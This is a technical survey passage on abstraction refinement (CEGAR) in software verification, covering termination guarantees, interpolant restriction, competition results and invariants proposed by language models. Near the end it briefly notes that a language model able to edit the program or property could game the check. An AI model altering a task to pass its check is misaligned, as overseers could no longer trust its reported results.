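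There is also no general way to tell whether better refinements would make a diverging refinement loop terminate. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a class of simple arithmetic programs, no algorithm can decide whether a given safety property can be proved by an invariant that is a union of polyhedra. A polyhedron is a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, such as x ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 5. Predicate abstraction with linear inequalities produces invariants that are unions of polyhedra.

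Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proves the same for invariants that consist of a single polyhedron at each program location. The proof turns any two-counter machine into a program that simulates it. The program also records the number of steps, t, and the sum y = 1 + 2 + ... + t. After each step, it copies t and y and counts the copies down by repeatedly subtracting the copy of t from the copy of y, then subtracting one from the copy of t. After three steps of the machine, for example, the copies go from (3, 6) to (2, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The program is unsafe if a countdown ever ends with the copy of y below zero. This never happens, so the program is safe whether or not the machine stops.

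The program has a polyhedral invariant that excludes the unsafe states exactly when the machine stops. If the machine stops, the program has only finitely many reachable states, and Monniaux constructs polyhedra that contain them and form such an invariant. If the machine runs forever, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6), (4, 10) and so on lie on a parabola. A polyhedron that contains infinitely many of these points must also contain a straight ray along which t increases, and the parabola, which keeps getting steeper, eventually rises above any such ray. The polyhedron therefore includes points below the parabola, and a countdown from there ends below zero. For example, (3, 5) leads to (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, −1). So no polyhedral invariant can exclude the unsafe states in this case.

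A suitable invariant thus exists exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether one exists would solve the halting problem. This holds even for deterministic programs with six numerical variables. Monniaux adds that if a suitable invariant exists, one can in principle find it by listing all the candidate polyhedra and checking each in turn. This search never ends if there is no suitable invariant.

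## Refinement rules that succeed whenever a suitable proof exists

Checking every candidate invariant in turn eventually finds a proof if one exists, and refinement can have the same kind of guarantee. Jhala and McMillan point out that a tool could ignore its counterexamples and add all the predicates in its language one by one. An invariant contains finitely many predicates, so the tool would have all of them after finitely many rounds. But the work of predicate abstraction grows at least exponentially with the number of predicates, so such a tool would run out of time on almost any program. The challenge is to keep the guarantee while adding far fewer predicates.

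### Relative completeness

A verification method is complete if it terminates with a proof on every safe program. The halting problem rules this out for CEGAR, so a refinement rule can at best guarantee success on a well-defined class of safe programs. A rule is relatively complete if it succeeds whenever a stated reference method would succeed, or whenever a proof of a stated kind exists. Such a rule can still diverge when no proof of the right kind exists, but a poor choice of predicates alone cannot make it diverge.

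The term also has an older use, in which completeness is relative to an imaginary theorem prover that can settle every statement of arithmetic. *Automating Relatively Complete Verification of Higher-Order Functional Programs* (Unno, Terauchi and Kobayashi, 2013) draws on this older use for programs that pass functions to other functions. Ball and colleagues instead compare refinement with another verification method, and their theorem prover can be weak, since it only has to prove that "A and B" implies A and that A implies "A or B".

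All these guarantees depend on the fact that if the predicates can express a suitable invariant, checking the abstract model finds a proof. Ball and colleagues prove this by showing, step by step, that the check only reaches states inside the invariant. It starts inside because all initial states satisfy the invariant. If the states reached so far lie inside, one more step of the program stays inside because every transition preserves the invariant. The check then rounds the result up to the smallest set that the predicates can describe, which still fits inside the invariant because the invariant is itself such a set. The check therefore never reaches an unsafe state, and refinement only has to supply the predicates.

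### Oracle-guided widening

Ball and colleagues base their reference method on widening, a technique that makes the search for an invariant converge by dropping conditions. Suppose a loop increments x, and the states before the increment satisfy x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n. The upper bound n keeps changing during the search. Dropping it leaves x ≥ 0, which holds after any number of passes.

Dropping the wrong conditions causes false alarms. If x and y both start between 0 and 2, and each pass adds 2 to both, they never differ by more than 2. Widening that drops the upper bounds leaves only x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. These conditions allow x = 4 and y = 0, so if that state is unsafe, the search cannot prove the program safe.

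Oracle-guided widening assumes an oracle that always picks the right conditions to drop and the right time to drop them. Nobody can build such an oracle, but the method sets a high standard because it finds a proof whenever some sequence of choices would lead to one. The search can also run backwards from the unsafe states, repeatedly adding the states that lead to them. It proves the program safe if it converges without including an initial state.

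The refinement rule that meets this standard also works backwards, starting from the condition that describes the unsafe states. In each round it calculates what would have to hold one step earlier and adds every basic condition in the result as a predicate. Ball and colleagues prove that whenever backward search with oracle-guided widening proves a program safe, backward search of the abstract model with this refinement rule also terminates with a proof. They prove the same for forward search of the abstract model, which CEGAR tools usually use, provided that refinement still works backwards.

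The proof depends on how a backward step is calculated. For x ≥ 3 to hold after x increases by one, x + 1 ≥ 3 must hold before, so the calculation replaces x by x + 1. It treats each basic condition separately. The refinement rule and the oracle's search start with the same conditions. If the rule has all the oracle's conditions in one round, it also has them after the next backward step, and the oracle can then only drop some. So if the oracle's search finds a proof after n rounds, the rule has every predicate in that proof by the same round, and the check of the abstract model succeeds. The rule needs no oracle because it never drops a condition, but its set of predicates is larger as a result.

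Refinement can even succeed where the oracle fails. Ball and colleagues describe a program with two independent branches. One branch raises x and y together from zero, lowers them together until x is zero, and reports an error if y is not zero. A proof needs the predicates x = y and, for the moments when only one variable has changed, x = y + 1. Dropping conditions cannot create these predicates, but if the other branch happens to produce them, the abstract model can use them in both branches.

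### Why the direction of refinement matters

Forward refinement calculates which states the program reaches after one step, two steps and so on, and takes its predicates from the results. Ball and colleagues show with this program that it lacks the guarantee:

- L1 sets x to 0.
- L2 is a loop that adds 1 to x for as long as x is at least 0.
- L3 ends the program unless y equals 25.
- L4 ends the program unless y differs from 25.
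- L5 sets z to −1.
- L6 is a loop that subtracts 1 from z until z is 0. The error comes straight after it.

The program is safe for three separate reasons. With unbounded integers, it never leaves the loop at L2, y cannot be both equal and unequal to 25, and the loop at L6 would never end either, since z starts at −1 and goes down. The contradiction about y gives the simplest proof, but it lies between two endless loops. In the first four rounds, the two kinds of refinement add these conditions, among others:

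| Round | Forward refinement | Backward refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | z = 0 |
| 2 | x = 1 | z = 1, −1 = 0 |
| 3 | x = 2 | z = 2, y ≠ 25 |
| 4 | x = 3 | z = 3, y = 25 |

Forward refinement follows the real program, which stays at L2 forever, so it only produces predicates about x. Whenever x takes a value for which there is no predicate yet, the abstract model can't determine its value and allows it to be negative. The model can then leave the loop, pass both tests because it has no predicates about y, and reach the error.

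Backward refinement starts at the error and soon reaches the loop at L6. It follows both routes into the loop's test, one from the loop's body and one from L5, so it gets past the loop while still collecting predicates from inside it. At L5, which sets z to −1, the requirement z = 0 becomes −1 = 0. A tool that discarded this impossible condition would go no further back than L5 and would collect z = 0, z = 1, z = 2 and so on forever. Ball and colleagues deliberately keep the condition, so their rule reaches the tests of y and yields a proof in the fourth round.

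Forward search with oracle-guided widening also proves this program safe, by dropping every condition on x. Forward refinement therefore fails on a program that its own reference method can prove safe. Writing x = 0 as the two conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 fixes the problem for this program, because the predicate x ≥ 0 then keeps the abstract model inside the first loop. Ball and colleagues leave open whether some forward rule is relatively complete in general.

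The round-by-round comparison with the oracle fails for forward steps because the result of a step from several conditions together cannot be found by combining the results from each one. For example, the assignment x := 0 leads to x = 0 both from x = 1 and from x = 2. Combining these results gives x = 0, but no state satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, so the two conditions together have no successor states.

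Even backward refinement diverges on the earlier program that decreases x and y together, starting from i and j. This does not contradict the theorem, because backward reasoning there produces only comparisons with growing constants, and an oracle that can only drop conditions never produces x = y from them.

### Restricting the language of interpolants

Jhala and McMillan set a higher standard, calling a method complete for predicate abstraction if it proves every program that can be proved with some finite set of quantifier-free predicates, wherever those predicates come from. Their method takes predicates from interpolants but restricts the language of the interpolants. It uses a sequence of languages L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on, each containing the one before. Each language combines finitely many basic conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and every basic condition appears in some language.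 For example, L_k might allow only numbers from −k to k.

The procedure starts with no predicates and k = 0:

1. Check the program with the current predicates. If there is no counterexample, report that the program is safe.
2. Otherwise, look for an interpolant for the counterexample in L_k.
3. If there is one, add its predicates and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, increase k by one and go back to step 1.

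Jhala and McMillan prove that this procedure is complete for predicate abstraction. They first show that a set of predicates rules out a path exactly when the path has an interpolant that uses only those predicates. The rest is a counting argument:

- Every round either adds a new predicate or increases k. The current predicates do not rule out the counterexample, so any interpolant for it must contain a predicate that the tool does not yet have.
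- The procedure cannot stay at the same k forever. All its predicates belong to L_k, which has only finitely many.
- k cannot increase forever if the program has a proof. A proof uses finitely many predicates, so some language L_m contains all of them. These predicates rule out every path to an error, so every counterexample has an interpolant in L_m, and the procedure never goes beyond k = m.

The procedure therefore stops, and it can stop only by reporting that the program is safe. If L_m has N basic conditions, there are at most N + m refinement rounds. The argument resembles the one for finite systems, with the predicates of L_m in place of the concrete states. Here, however, nobody knows m in advance, so a user cannot use the bound to decide when to give up.

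The procedure as written is meant for safe programs. A real violation has no interpolant in any language, so k would increase forever. A practical tool must therefore also check whether each counterexample is real.

### How banning a constant produces a general predicate

On the program with x, y, i and j, the counterexample with one pass through the loop previously led to the predicates x = i − 1 and y = j − 1. If L_0 allows no number other than zero, it excludes these predicates because they contain the constant 1. One possible interpolant is then "if i = j, then x = y". This formula follows from x = i − 1 and y = j − 1, contains no numbers, and contradicts the combination of i = j, x = 0 and y ≠ 0, which must hold for the assertion to fail.

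This formula, x = y whenever i = j, is also the invariant that proves the whole program, because it is true after any number of passes. The statement x = i − 1 is true only after exactly one pass, so removing the constant removed the part of the explanation that was specific to one path. The procedure finishes at L_0 without increasing k.

Jhala and McMillan built a split prover because an ordinary theorem prover does not look for interpolants in a restricted language. The split prover uses a separate prover for each step of the path and gives it information about that step only. Neighbouring provers may exchange only facts written in the current language. If one of them derives x ≤ y − 1 and the language allows only the constant zero, it can pass on only the weaker fact x ≤ y. Any contradiction that the provers reach together yields an interpolant in the language.

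The completeness theorem assumes that this search finds an interpolant whenever one exists. Jhala and McMillan's prover meets this condition for rational numbers but not for integers. For integers, they added two simple rules that seemed to be enough in most practical cases, so the theorem does not fully cover the tool they tested.

### The test on 13 programs

The experiment in which Blast diverged on five of 13 small C programs also included the restricted version of Blast and two other tools, SatAbs and Magic, which find predicates by working backwards. Most of the programs fill, copy or join arrays and strings. The results were as follows:

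| Tool | Proved safe | Refinement failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatAbs | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Magic | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Blast | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Blast with restricted interpolants | 12 | 0 | 1 |

SatAbs and Magic did not diverge. Their refinement steps eventually stopped producing new predicates, except in three cases where Magic wrongly reported a violation. Comparing the two versions of Blast is more informative because it isolates the effect of the restriction. The restricted version could prove four of the five programs on which the unrestricted version had diverged, and every successful run took less than 30 seconds.

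In this version, L_k allowed differences between variables of up to k, and limits on single variables within k of a constant in the program. The one remaining program needed the invariant i ≤ j ≤ 200, which first appears in L_200, and the tool ran out of time before getting there. The theorem doesn't bound the running time, so this failure doesn't contradict it. Jhala and McMillan suggest also allowing differences close to the large constants in the program, which would put such an invariant in an earlier language.

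These are the same hand-picked programs as before, so the gain on ordinary code remains unknown. Jhala and McMillan also measured how much the restriction slows the prover on two device drivers. The split prover was only slightly slower than a conventional one, but the comparison excluded two paths that have no interpolant in L_0.

### Relaxing the restriction

Jhala and McMillan's procedure must determine exactly whether L_k contains an interpolant. If it misses one, it may increase k past the language that contains the proof, and the termination argument no longer holds. *Relaxed Stratification* (Terauchi and Unno, 2015) shows that this exact search is hard. For linear arithmetic over the real numbers, deciding whether any refutation of a counterexample exists is coNP-complete, about as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true. Deciding whether a refutation exists in a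 given finite language can be Σ2-complete, about as hard as deciding whether some of a formula's variables can be set so that it is true for all values of the rest. Most theorists believe this second problem is harder.

One likely reason is that even a small language contains many candidates. One of Terauchi and Unno's examples consists of pairs of linear inequalities in five variables, in which every number is −1, 0 or 1. Each pair has 12 numbers, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 combinations, and the tool has to choose one for every point along the path.

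Terauchi and Unno replace each L_k by two finite sets of predicates, a base and an extension. The refinement step may return a refutation that uses predicates from either set, and it must return one if the base alone is enough. If every refutation needs the extension, the step may instead report that there is none. The bases grow with k, and each predicate of the underlying theory eventually enters them. Jhala and McMillan's method is the special case in which the extension is empty.

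They prove that if some set of predicates in the theory is enough for the tool's abstract check to prove the program safe, the loop terminates and reports "safe". To see why, suppose the loop ran forever. Each refutation adds at least one new predicate, and each level has only finitely many, so k would increase without bound. But at some level the base contains all the predicates of the proof. These predicates also refute every counterexample, so from that level on the refinement step always returns a refutation and k stops increasing, which is a contradiction.

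The extension lets the tool use the exact search sparingly. Terauchi and Unno break the refutation of a counterexample into many small problems, solve each in the base language, and combine the answers with "and" and "or". The combinations may lie outside the base language, but there are only finitely many.

They also apply the restriction only at selected points along a path and use an ordinary solver for the rest. This still produces only finitely many predicates, because every stretch between two selected points has bounded length and comes from the same program text. There are therefore finitely many stretches, with finitely many possible conditions at their ends.

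The tests covered 318 refinement problems from 139 OCaml programs, with a limit of 100 seconds. The ordinary solver, which has no guarantee, was the fastest. The relaxed method was only a little slower, while the exact method timed out on many problems that the other two solved quickly.

When Terauchi and Unno measured the time to verify whole programs, none of the three methods was clearly best. The ordinary solver finished slightly more programs within the limit, but it also timed out on some that the complete methods proved. They found that the complete methods sometimes collect more useless predicates, because these methods must work through the lower levels before reaching the one that contains the proof. Their verifier slows down exponentially as predicates accumulate, so a method that is certain to finish can still be slower than the ordinary solver when the ordinary solver happens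 to make good choices.

### Bounds from the size of the proof

The size of the smallest proof can limit the number of rounds if refinement always returns small sets of predicates. Let s be the size of the smallest set of predicates that proves the program safe. Suppose that for each counterexample, the refinement step returns a set of size at most f(r), where r is the size of the smallest set that refutes the counterexample and f is a fixed polynomial. Suppose also that there are at most c^n sets of size up to n, for some constant c. This holds, for example, if size is the number of symbols needed to write the predicates. The loop then ends after at most c^f(s) rounds.

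A proof of the whole program also refutes each of the program's counterexamples, so r is never more than s, and refinement never returns a set larger than f(s). It also never returns the same set twice, because the current predicates always fail to refute the current counterexample. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of sets of size up to f(s).

This bound is finite but can be enormous. With 20 possible symbols and a proof ten symbols long, the bound is more than ten trillion, even if refinement always finds the smallest set.

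The bound is much lower if size counts symbols, the abstract check can combine predicates with "and" and "or", and each counterexample covers all runs up to a certain number of passes through the loops. The k-th counterexample is then a copy of the program with every loop unrolled k times. Refinement ends after at most (f(s) + 2)^h + 1 rounds, where h is the largest number of heads that any loop in the program has. A loop head is a point where the program can enter the loop, and ordinary loops have just one. For the proof of ten symbols, the bound is 13 rounds instead of ten trillion.

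The argument is simplest for a single loop. A refutation of the unrolled program attaches a condition to the loop head before each pass, and one pass from any state that satisfies a condition leads to a state that satisfies the next. A set of size f(s) contains at most f(s) predicates, so with "true" and "false" there are at most f(s) + 2 possible conditions. If the program has been unrolled further than that, some condition must occur twice, say before the third pass and again before the seventh. Joining the conditions before the first six passes with "or" then gives an inductive invariant, because a pass from any of the first five leads to the next, and a pass from the sixth leads back to the third. This invariant excludes the error because each of the six conditions does.

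This also explains how a preference for small refutations handles the program that uses x, y, i and j. If refinement uses predicates such as x = i − 1, x = i − 2 and x = i − 3, it needs more of them as the counterexamples get longer. The predicates in "if i = j, then x = y" refute all the counterexamples without any additions, so refinement eventually chooses them because they give a smaller refutation.

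Both bounds apply only to the number of rounds, not to the work within each round, and finding a small refutation can be hard. The better bound also depends on measuring size in symbols. With an artificial measure that satisfies only the general condition on the number of sets, there is a program on which the loop can take 2^s rounds.

*Reductions for Safety Proofs (Extended Version)* (2019) gives a tighter bound for a loop that tries to prove safety for a reduction of the program, meaning a selection of runs whose safety implies that of all the others. Suppose an ideal proof covers one such reduction. If the loop refutes the counterexamples covered by this proof using only the proof's assertions, it ends after at most as many rounds as the proof has assertions. No tool can guarantee this condition without already having the proof, but the paper reports that interpolation-based methods approximate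 it well.

### Programs whose invariant lies outside the language

None of these rules helps if the language contains no suitable invariant. Jhala and McMillan's procedure then works through L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on forever. A user watching it cannot tell this run from one that will find its first suitable invariant in L_200.

No value of k is large enough to prove the earlier program that sets an array to zero, because the refinement step would have to supply a predicate that already contains the quantifier. In preliminary work, Jhala and McMillan allowed interpolants to contain quantifiers and obtained predicates that prove this program. Terauchi and Unno cite later work by McMillan (2008) that applies the same sequence of growing languages to quantified invariants.

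Programs that build linked structures in memory raise a similar problem, since a proof may have to describe every cell in a list of any length. *Counterexample-Guided Focus* presents a tool that infers quantified invariants for such programs. The tool uses counterexamples to adjust the precision of each step of the analysis, so that it tracks fine detail only where a false alarm has shown it to be necessary.

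## How verification tools meet and limit divergence

A relatively complete refinement rule eventually finishes if a suitable proof exists, but users can usually wait only minutes or hours. Tool builders therefore also use heuristics that make divergence less likely or stop it early.

### How often verifiers fail to finish

SV-COMP, an annual competition, is the largest comparison of software verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs. In each task, a tool had to decide whether a program has a certain property, such as never reaching an error or never overflowing an integer. It had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. In many categories, a correct verdict earned points only if a separate program, the validator, could confirm the accompanying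 evidence.

CPAchecker, Ultimate Automizer and Theta all use CEGAR, alongside other techniques. The report gives these counts for the first two:

| Tool | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | Wrong | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 13,836 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 16,550 | 736 | 10 | 19,106 |

CPAchecker thus gave no usable verdict on 38% of the tasks, and Ultimate Automizer on 52%. These shares depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the detailed results from SV-COMP (2026), the Hardness category alone contains 6,789 tasks, and CPAchecker's score there implies roughly 4,000 more proofs than Ultimate Automizer's, which accounts for most of the gap between the two tools. Ultimate Automizer won the overall ranking, which gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

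The published figures for Theta are scores, with two points for a proof, one for a real violation and large penalties for wrong verdicts. Theta scored 11,556 overall, against 31,472 for Ultimate Automizer. The three tools' scores are much closer in the Loops category, which has 764 tasks worth up to 1,319 points. Ultimate Automizer scored 852 in that category, CPAchecker 793 and Theta 736.

A timeout does not prove divergence. The tool may have been stuck on a single hard formula, or still searching an abstract model that had grown too large. The competition report also does not separate timeouts from crashes, lack of memory and unsupported language features.

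An older experiment does separate them. Dangl (2018) ran several of CPAchecker's analyses on the same 5,687 tasks:

| Analysis | Correct | Timeouts | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate abstraction with CEGAR | 2,840 | 2,497 | 14 |
| Tracking of exact values, with CEGAR | 3,046 | 1,554 | 1 |
| Tracking of exact values, without CEGAR | 2,365 | 2,376 | 1 |
| Bounded model checking | 1,757 | 3,379 | 381 |

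Bounded model checking searches all program executions up to a certain length and has no abstraction to refine, yet it timed out most often. When the analysis tracked exact values, adding a refinement loop reduced the number of timeouts by about a third. Most of these timeouts must therefore have causes other than endless refinement. A diverging run continues until it hits the time or memory limit, so at most 2,511 of the predicate abstraction runs (44%) can have diverged, and the true share could be far lower.

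Whether a tool times out can also depend on how the problem is presented. Somorjai, Dobos-Kovács and colleagues (2024), in *Bottoms Up for CHCs*, ran Theta on 585 problems stated as logical rules, which they translated into programs in two ways. The forward translation starts from the known facts and works towards a violation, while the backward translation starts from the violation and works back. Every run ended in a correct verdict or a timeout at 300 seconds. One CEGAR configuration of Theta solved 114 problems with the backward translation and 328 with the forward one, so at least 214 of its timeouts with the backward translation were on problems it could solve in the other form.

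### Putting the loop back into the path

Interpolants often lead to divergence because they explain a single path, and a path contains no loops. It is a flat list of statements, in which a program's loop appears only as repeated copies of its body. Greitschus, Dietsch and Podelski (2017), in *Refining Trace Abstraction using Abstract Interpretation*, put the loop back before looking for an explanation. Slightly simplified, their example is:

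```
x = 0; y = 42;
while (x < 100) x++;
assert (x == 100 && y == 42);
```

The first counterexample skips the loop, which is impossible because x is 0 and leaving the loop requires x ≥ 100. The solver's explanation is x = 0. The next counterexample makes one pass, and the explanation is x = 1. This continues for about a hundred rounds, although the invariant x ≤ 100 and y = 42 would rule out all of these counterexamples at once. Solvers tend not to find this invariant because they are biased toward the smallest contradiction, and x = 1 already contradicts x ≥ 100. They would derive x ≤ 100 only if they also used the condition for the assertion to fail.

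The new method relies on abstract interpretation, which calculates a condition for each line of a program that covers every state the program can be in there. The conditions all have a fixed form, such as an interval for each variable. Widening ensures that the calculation ends. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. If the path does not go through a loop, refine with an ordinary solver.
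2. Otherwise, build a smaller program from the statements on the path, connected as they are in the original. If the path enters a loop and returns to its start, the smaller program contains that loop and allows any number of passes.
3. If an earlier round has already analysed this smaller program, refine with the ordinary solver.
4. Otherwise, apply abstract interpretation to it. If the resulting conditions rule out the error, use them for the refinement, which then removes the counterexamples for every number of passes.
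5. If they do not, refine with the ordinary solver.

In the example, the path with one pass produces a program that contains the whole loop. Interval analysis finds that whenever the program reaches the start of the loop, x is between 0 and 100 and y is 42. The program can leave the loop only when x is at least 100, so x is then exactly 100 and the assertion holds. The second round therefore finds the invariant regardless of how many passes the real program makes.

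Analysing a smaller program also makes abstract interpretation more precise. If it analysed the whole program, it might have to merge states from many branches, and the resulting conditions could be too weak to exclude the error.

Greitschus and colleagues added the method to Ultimate Automizer and tested it on 214 C programs from the SV-COMP 2016 collection, 133 of them safe and 81 unsafe. The time limit was 90 seconds. They tried several forms of condition, including octagons, which limit the sum or difference of two variables, and congruences, which can state, for example, that a variable is even:

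| Method | Solved | Timeouts | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refinement only | 97 | 110 | 7 |
| With intervals | 91 | 104 | 19 |
| With octagons | 100 | 106 | 8 |
| With octagons and congruences | 103 | 98 | 13 |

The best version had 12 fewer timeouts than the original but solved only six more programs, because it also crashed more often. Intervals made the tool worse. Three programs were solvable only with ordinary refinement, so the extra analysis can use up time that the tool needs elsewhere.

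The method does not guarantee termination, because step 5 falls back on a refinement that can diverge. This happens with the earlier program that copies i and j into x and y and counts both copies down. The only octagon conditions that hold throughout its loop are x ≤ i and y ≤ j. They allow a state with i = 1, j = 1, x = 0 and y = 1, in which the assertion fails. Octagons therefore cannot prove the program safe, and the tool returns to explaining one path at a time.

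### Choosing between explanations

A path may be impossible for several independent reasons, and some lead to better predicates than others. An ordinary solver returns whichever reason it finds first. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2015), in *Refinement Selection*, make the verifier compare them, and illustrate why with a program like this:

```
b = any_number(); i = 0;
if (b != 0) while (i < 1000) { f(i); i++; }
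if (i != 0 && b == 0) error();
```

The program is safe because i changes only if b is not zero. Suppose the first counterexample enters the branch for b ≠ 0, leaves the loop immediately and goes on to the error. This path is impossible for two reasons. First, b would have to be non-zero at first and zero later, although it never changes. Second, i would have to be at least 1,000 right after the program has set it to 0.

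Either reason is enough to remove this path. If the tool starts tracking i, it may have to follow the loop through every value of i from 0 to 1,000. Tracking b instead rules out every path that goes through the loop, regardless of the number of passes. One more round rules out the path that skips the loop, where i is still 0, and completes the proof.

The tool finds the alternatives by deleting some of the tests along the path. If the shortened path is still impossible, then any explanation for it is also valid for the full path. The procedure has three steps:

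1. Produce several shortened paths that are each still impossible.
2. Calculate a refinement for each of them in the usual way.
3. Score the refinements and keep the best one.

The tool can score a refinement by how the program uses each variable in it. Variables that act as yes-or-no switches get a low score, loop counters get a very high one, and the refinement's score is the product of its variables' scores. If the switch b scores 2 and the loop counter i scores 1,000, the tool chooses the refinement that uses b over the one that uses i. The tool can also score refinements by how far along the path the new information first becomes necessary, since this affects how much of the abstract model it has to rebuild.

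A tool can use the same idea to choose which kind of analysis to refine. CPAchecker can combine the tracking of exact values with predicate abstraction. An earlier version always tried exact values first, because they are supposed to need less computation, and used predicates only if that failed. It could therefore start unrolling a loop that a single predicate would have handled. With refinement selection, the tool compares both options for every path. Beyer and colleagues report that selection often avoids an explosion in the number of states on programs where existing approaches diverge.

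When a proof requires unrolling the loop, a tool that avoids loop counters first wastes time on irrelevant variables. Selection also can't help when a path is impossible for only one reason. In the program with x, y, i and j, the path with one pass through the loop is impossible only because i = j, x = 0 and y ≠ 0 can't all hold at the end. Removing any one of these tests makes the path possible, so every shortened path that is still impossible contains all three. Jhala and McMillan's restriction on the language works here because it changes the explanation the solver produces for the same contradiction, whereas selection can only pick a different contradiction.

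### Stopping a stuck loop and switching methods

A tool can also stop one analysis and try another. Ádám, Bajczi and colleagues (2022), in *Theta*, describe a portfolio, meaning a set of analyses with rules for when to use each. Theta first checks whether the program uses floating-point numbers, operations on individual bits or ordinary integers. For integers, it also checks features such as the number of variables. It then selects the first combination of solver, abstraction and refinement method. Most combinations have their own time limit, between 30 and 500 seconds. If one reaches its limit, fails or gives no answer, Theta runs the next.

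Theta also checks between rounds whether the last refinement made progress. In theory it always does, but an implementation may be unable to use what the refinement step found. For example, some tools break the formula "if i = j, then x = y" into the predicates i = j and x = y and record only whether each is true, false or unknown. Such a model can't express that one depends on the other, so the same counterexample may return forever. Theta stops such a loop and treats the result as unknown.

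At SV-COMP 2022, Theta could translate about two thirds of the 6,163 tasks, and it gave 1,004 correct verdicts and 15 wrong ones. For 315 of the correct verdicts, the first analysis had failed and a later one succeeded. The failures included 181 timeouts, 72 solver problems and 19 refinements without progress, and some tasks had more than one failure. The check for progress therefore contributed to a small share of the successes, far fewer than simple time limits did.

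This is partly because the check cannot detect divergence in the sense used so far. A refinement loop that adds the predicates x = 1, x = 2, x = 3 and so on makes progress in every round, so only a time limit stops it.

Portfolios work because different analyses fail on different programs. In Dangl's experiment, a version of CPAchecker that ran several analyses in sequence solved 3,740 tasks, while the best single analysis solved 3,053. Similarly, Greitschus and colleagues' best setting solved 103 programs, but at least one setting solved each of 108 programs.

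A portfolio with the right schedule can have a termination guarantee. Suppose a tool cycles through three analyses, running each for one minute before pausing it and later resuming it, and never drops one. If any of them would finish after ten minutes on its own, the portfolio finishes within 30. The portfolio terminates whenever at least one of its members would, so including a relatively complete method gives the portfolio that method's guarantee. A portfolio that abandons an analysis at a fixed limit loses this property, because the dropped analysis may be the only one that would have finished.

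### Invariants proposed by language models

A language model can also read the program and suggest predicates and invariants that might prove it safe. The suggestions may be wrong, so a solver has to check that a suggestion is an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states before the verifier accepts it as a proof.

For the program with x, y, i and j, a language model might first suggest x = y. The solver rejects this because x and y can differ from the start, for example when i = 0 and j = 1. The tool can pass this example back to the model and ask for another suggestion. If the model then proposes "if i = j, then x = y", all three checks succeed, which proves the program safe even though the formula was a guess.

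A wrong suggestion therefore wastes the time needed to generate and reject it, but it cannot cause a wrong verdict. If the solver can't decide whether a condition is an invariant, the tool has to treat it as rejected. Assuming an unchecked condition would be unsound, since a false assumption could exclude a run that leads to a real error.

Suggested predicates need even less checking than suggested invariants. Predicate abstraction over-approximates the program whichever predicates it uses, so the tool can add a suggested predicate without knowing whether it is ever true. But each useless predicate can double the number of abstract states, so a model that suggests 20 of them can multiply that number by about a million in the worst case.

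SV-COMP already separates finding a proof from checking it. The evidence for a "safe" verdict can contain invariants. Beyer and Strejček note that such evidence makes it possible to use imprecise techniques such as machine learning. In 2026, the organisers cut the time allowed for checking this evidence from 15 minutes to five, to encourage tools to produce proofs much easier to check than to find.

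The verdict is then only as reliable as the checker. Ultimate Automizer, the highest-scoring validator for proofs of safety, correctly judged 74,061 pieces of evidence in 2026 and accepted 11 that the competition counted as incorrect. The competition often decides the right answer by a vote among validators, so these counts are not fully objective. The checker must also work with the original program and property, since a language model that could edit either might make the task easier instead of solving it.

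Checking a language model's suggestions does not ensure that it will ever make a good one. The model may keep proposing variations on the same wrong idea. If a suitable invariant exists and the model has some chance of producing any given formula on every attempt, it will eventually produce a suitable invariant with probability 1. But this guarantee is little better than that of listing all formulas in order, and the expected wait could be far too long.

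A language model can, however, work alongside a refinement rule with a termination guarantee. Suppose a tool uses Jhala and McMillan's procedure and asks a language model for a few extra predicates in each round, with a time limit on the request. The extra predicates only make the abstract model finer, so the termination argument still holds. The tool finishes whenever the original procedure would, within the same bound on the number of rounds. It may finish much sooner if the suggestions are good, but bad suggestions make each round take longer.

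Language models might also suggest invariants with quantifiers, which are needed to verify the program that sets an array to zero. The solver must then reason about quantified formulas, and it may not return an answer.

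## Infinite systems that reduce to finite ones

A system with infinitely many states can need only finitely many refinements, because most differences between its states may not affect what it can do next. For example, if a program counts upwards forever but only tests whether the count is negative, then counts of 5 and 5,000 are interchangeable.

### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if no sequence of steps and observations can tell them apart. An observation is one of finitely many facts about a state, such as the current line of the program or whether the state is unsafe. Formally, a bisimulation is a symmetric relation between states with two properties:

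- Related states give the same observations.
- If s and t are related and s has a transition to s′, then t has a transition to some t′ that is related to s′.

States are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and merging all bisimilar states gives the bisimulation quotient. In most abstract models, a transition from one class to another may be possible for only some of the states in the first class, but in the quotient it is possible for all of them. Every run of the quotient therefore matches a concrete run, so the quotient produces no false alarms.

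One example is a program that sets x to 0, keeps adding 1 to x while x ≥ 0, and would reach an error only after leaving the loop. Its quotient has four classes: the start, the loop with x ≥ 0, the loop with x < 0, and the error. Once the program enters the loop with x ≥ 0, it stays in that class forever, so it is safe.

Suppose CEGAR starts with one class per line. The first counterexample goes from the start to the loop and then to the error. The test reaches the loop with x = 0, which is a dead-end state, and the bad states are those with x < 0. The tool can separate dead-end states from bad ones by splitting off either kind. If it splits off the bad states, it obtains the quotient and finishes after one refinement. If it splits off the dead-end state instead, the next false alarm passes through x = 0 and fails at x = 1, the one after that fails at x = 2, and so on forever.

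Splitting off the bad states works because they are exactly the states in the failure class that have a transition into the next class. If both classes are unions of quotient classes, bisimilar states in the failure class either all have such a transition or all lack one, so the split never separates them. If the quotient has N classes and the loop starts with k, it refines at most N − k times. This is the same bound as for finite systems, with quotient classes in place of states.

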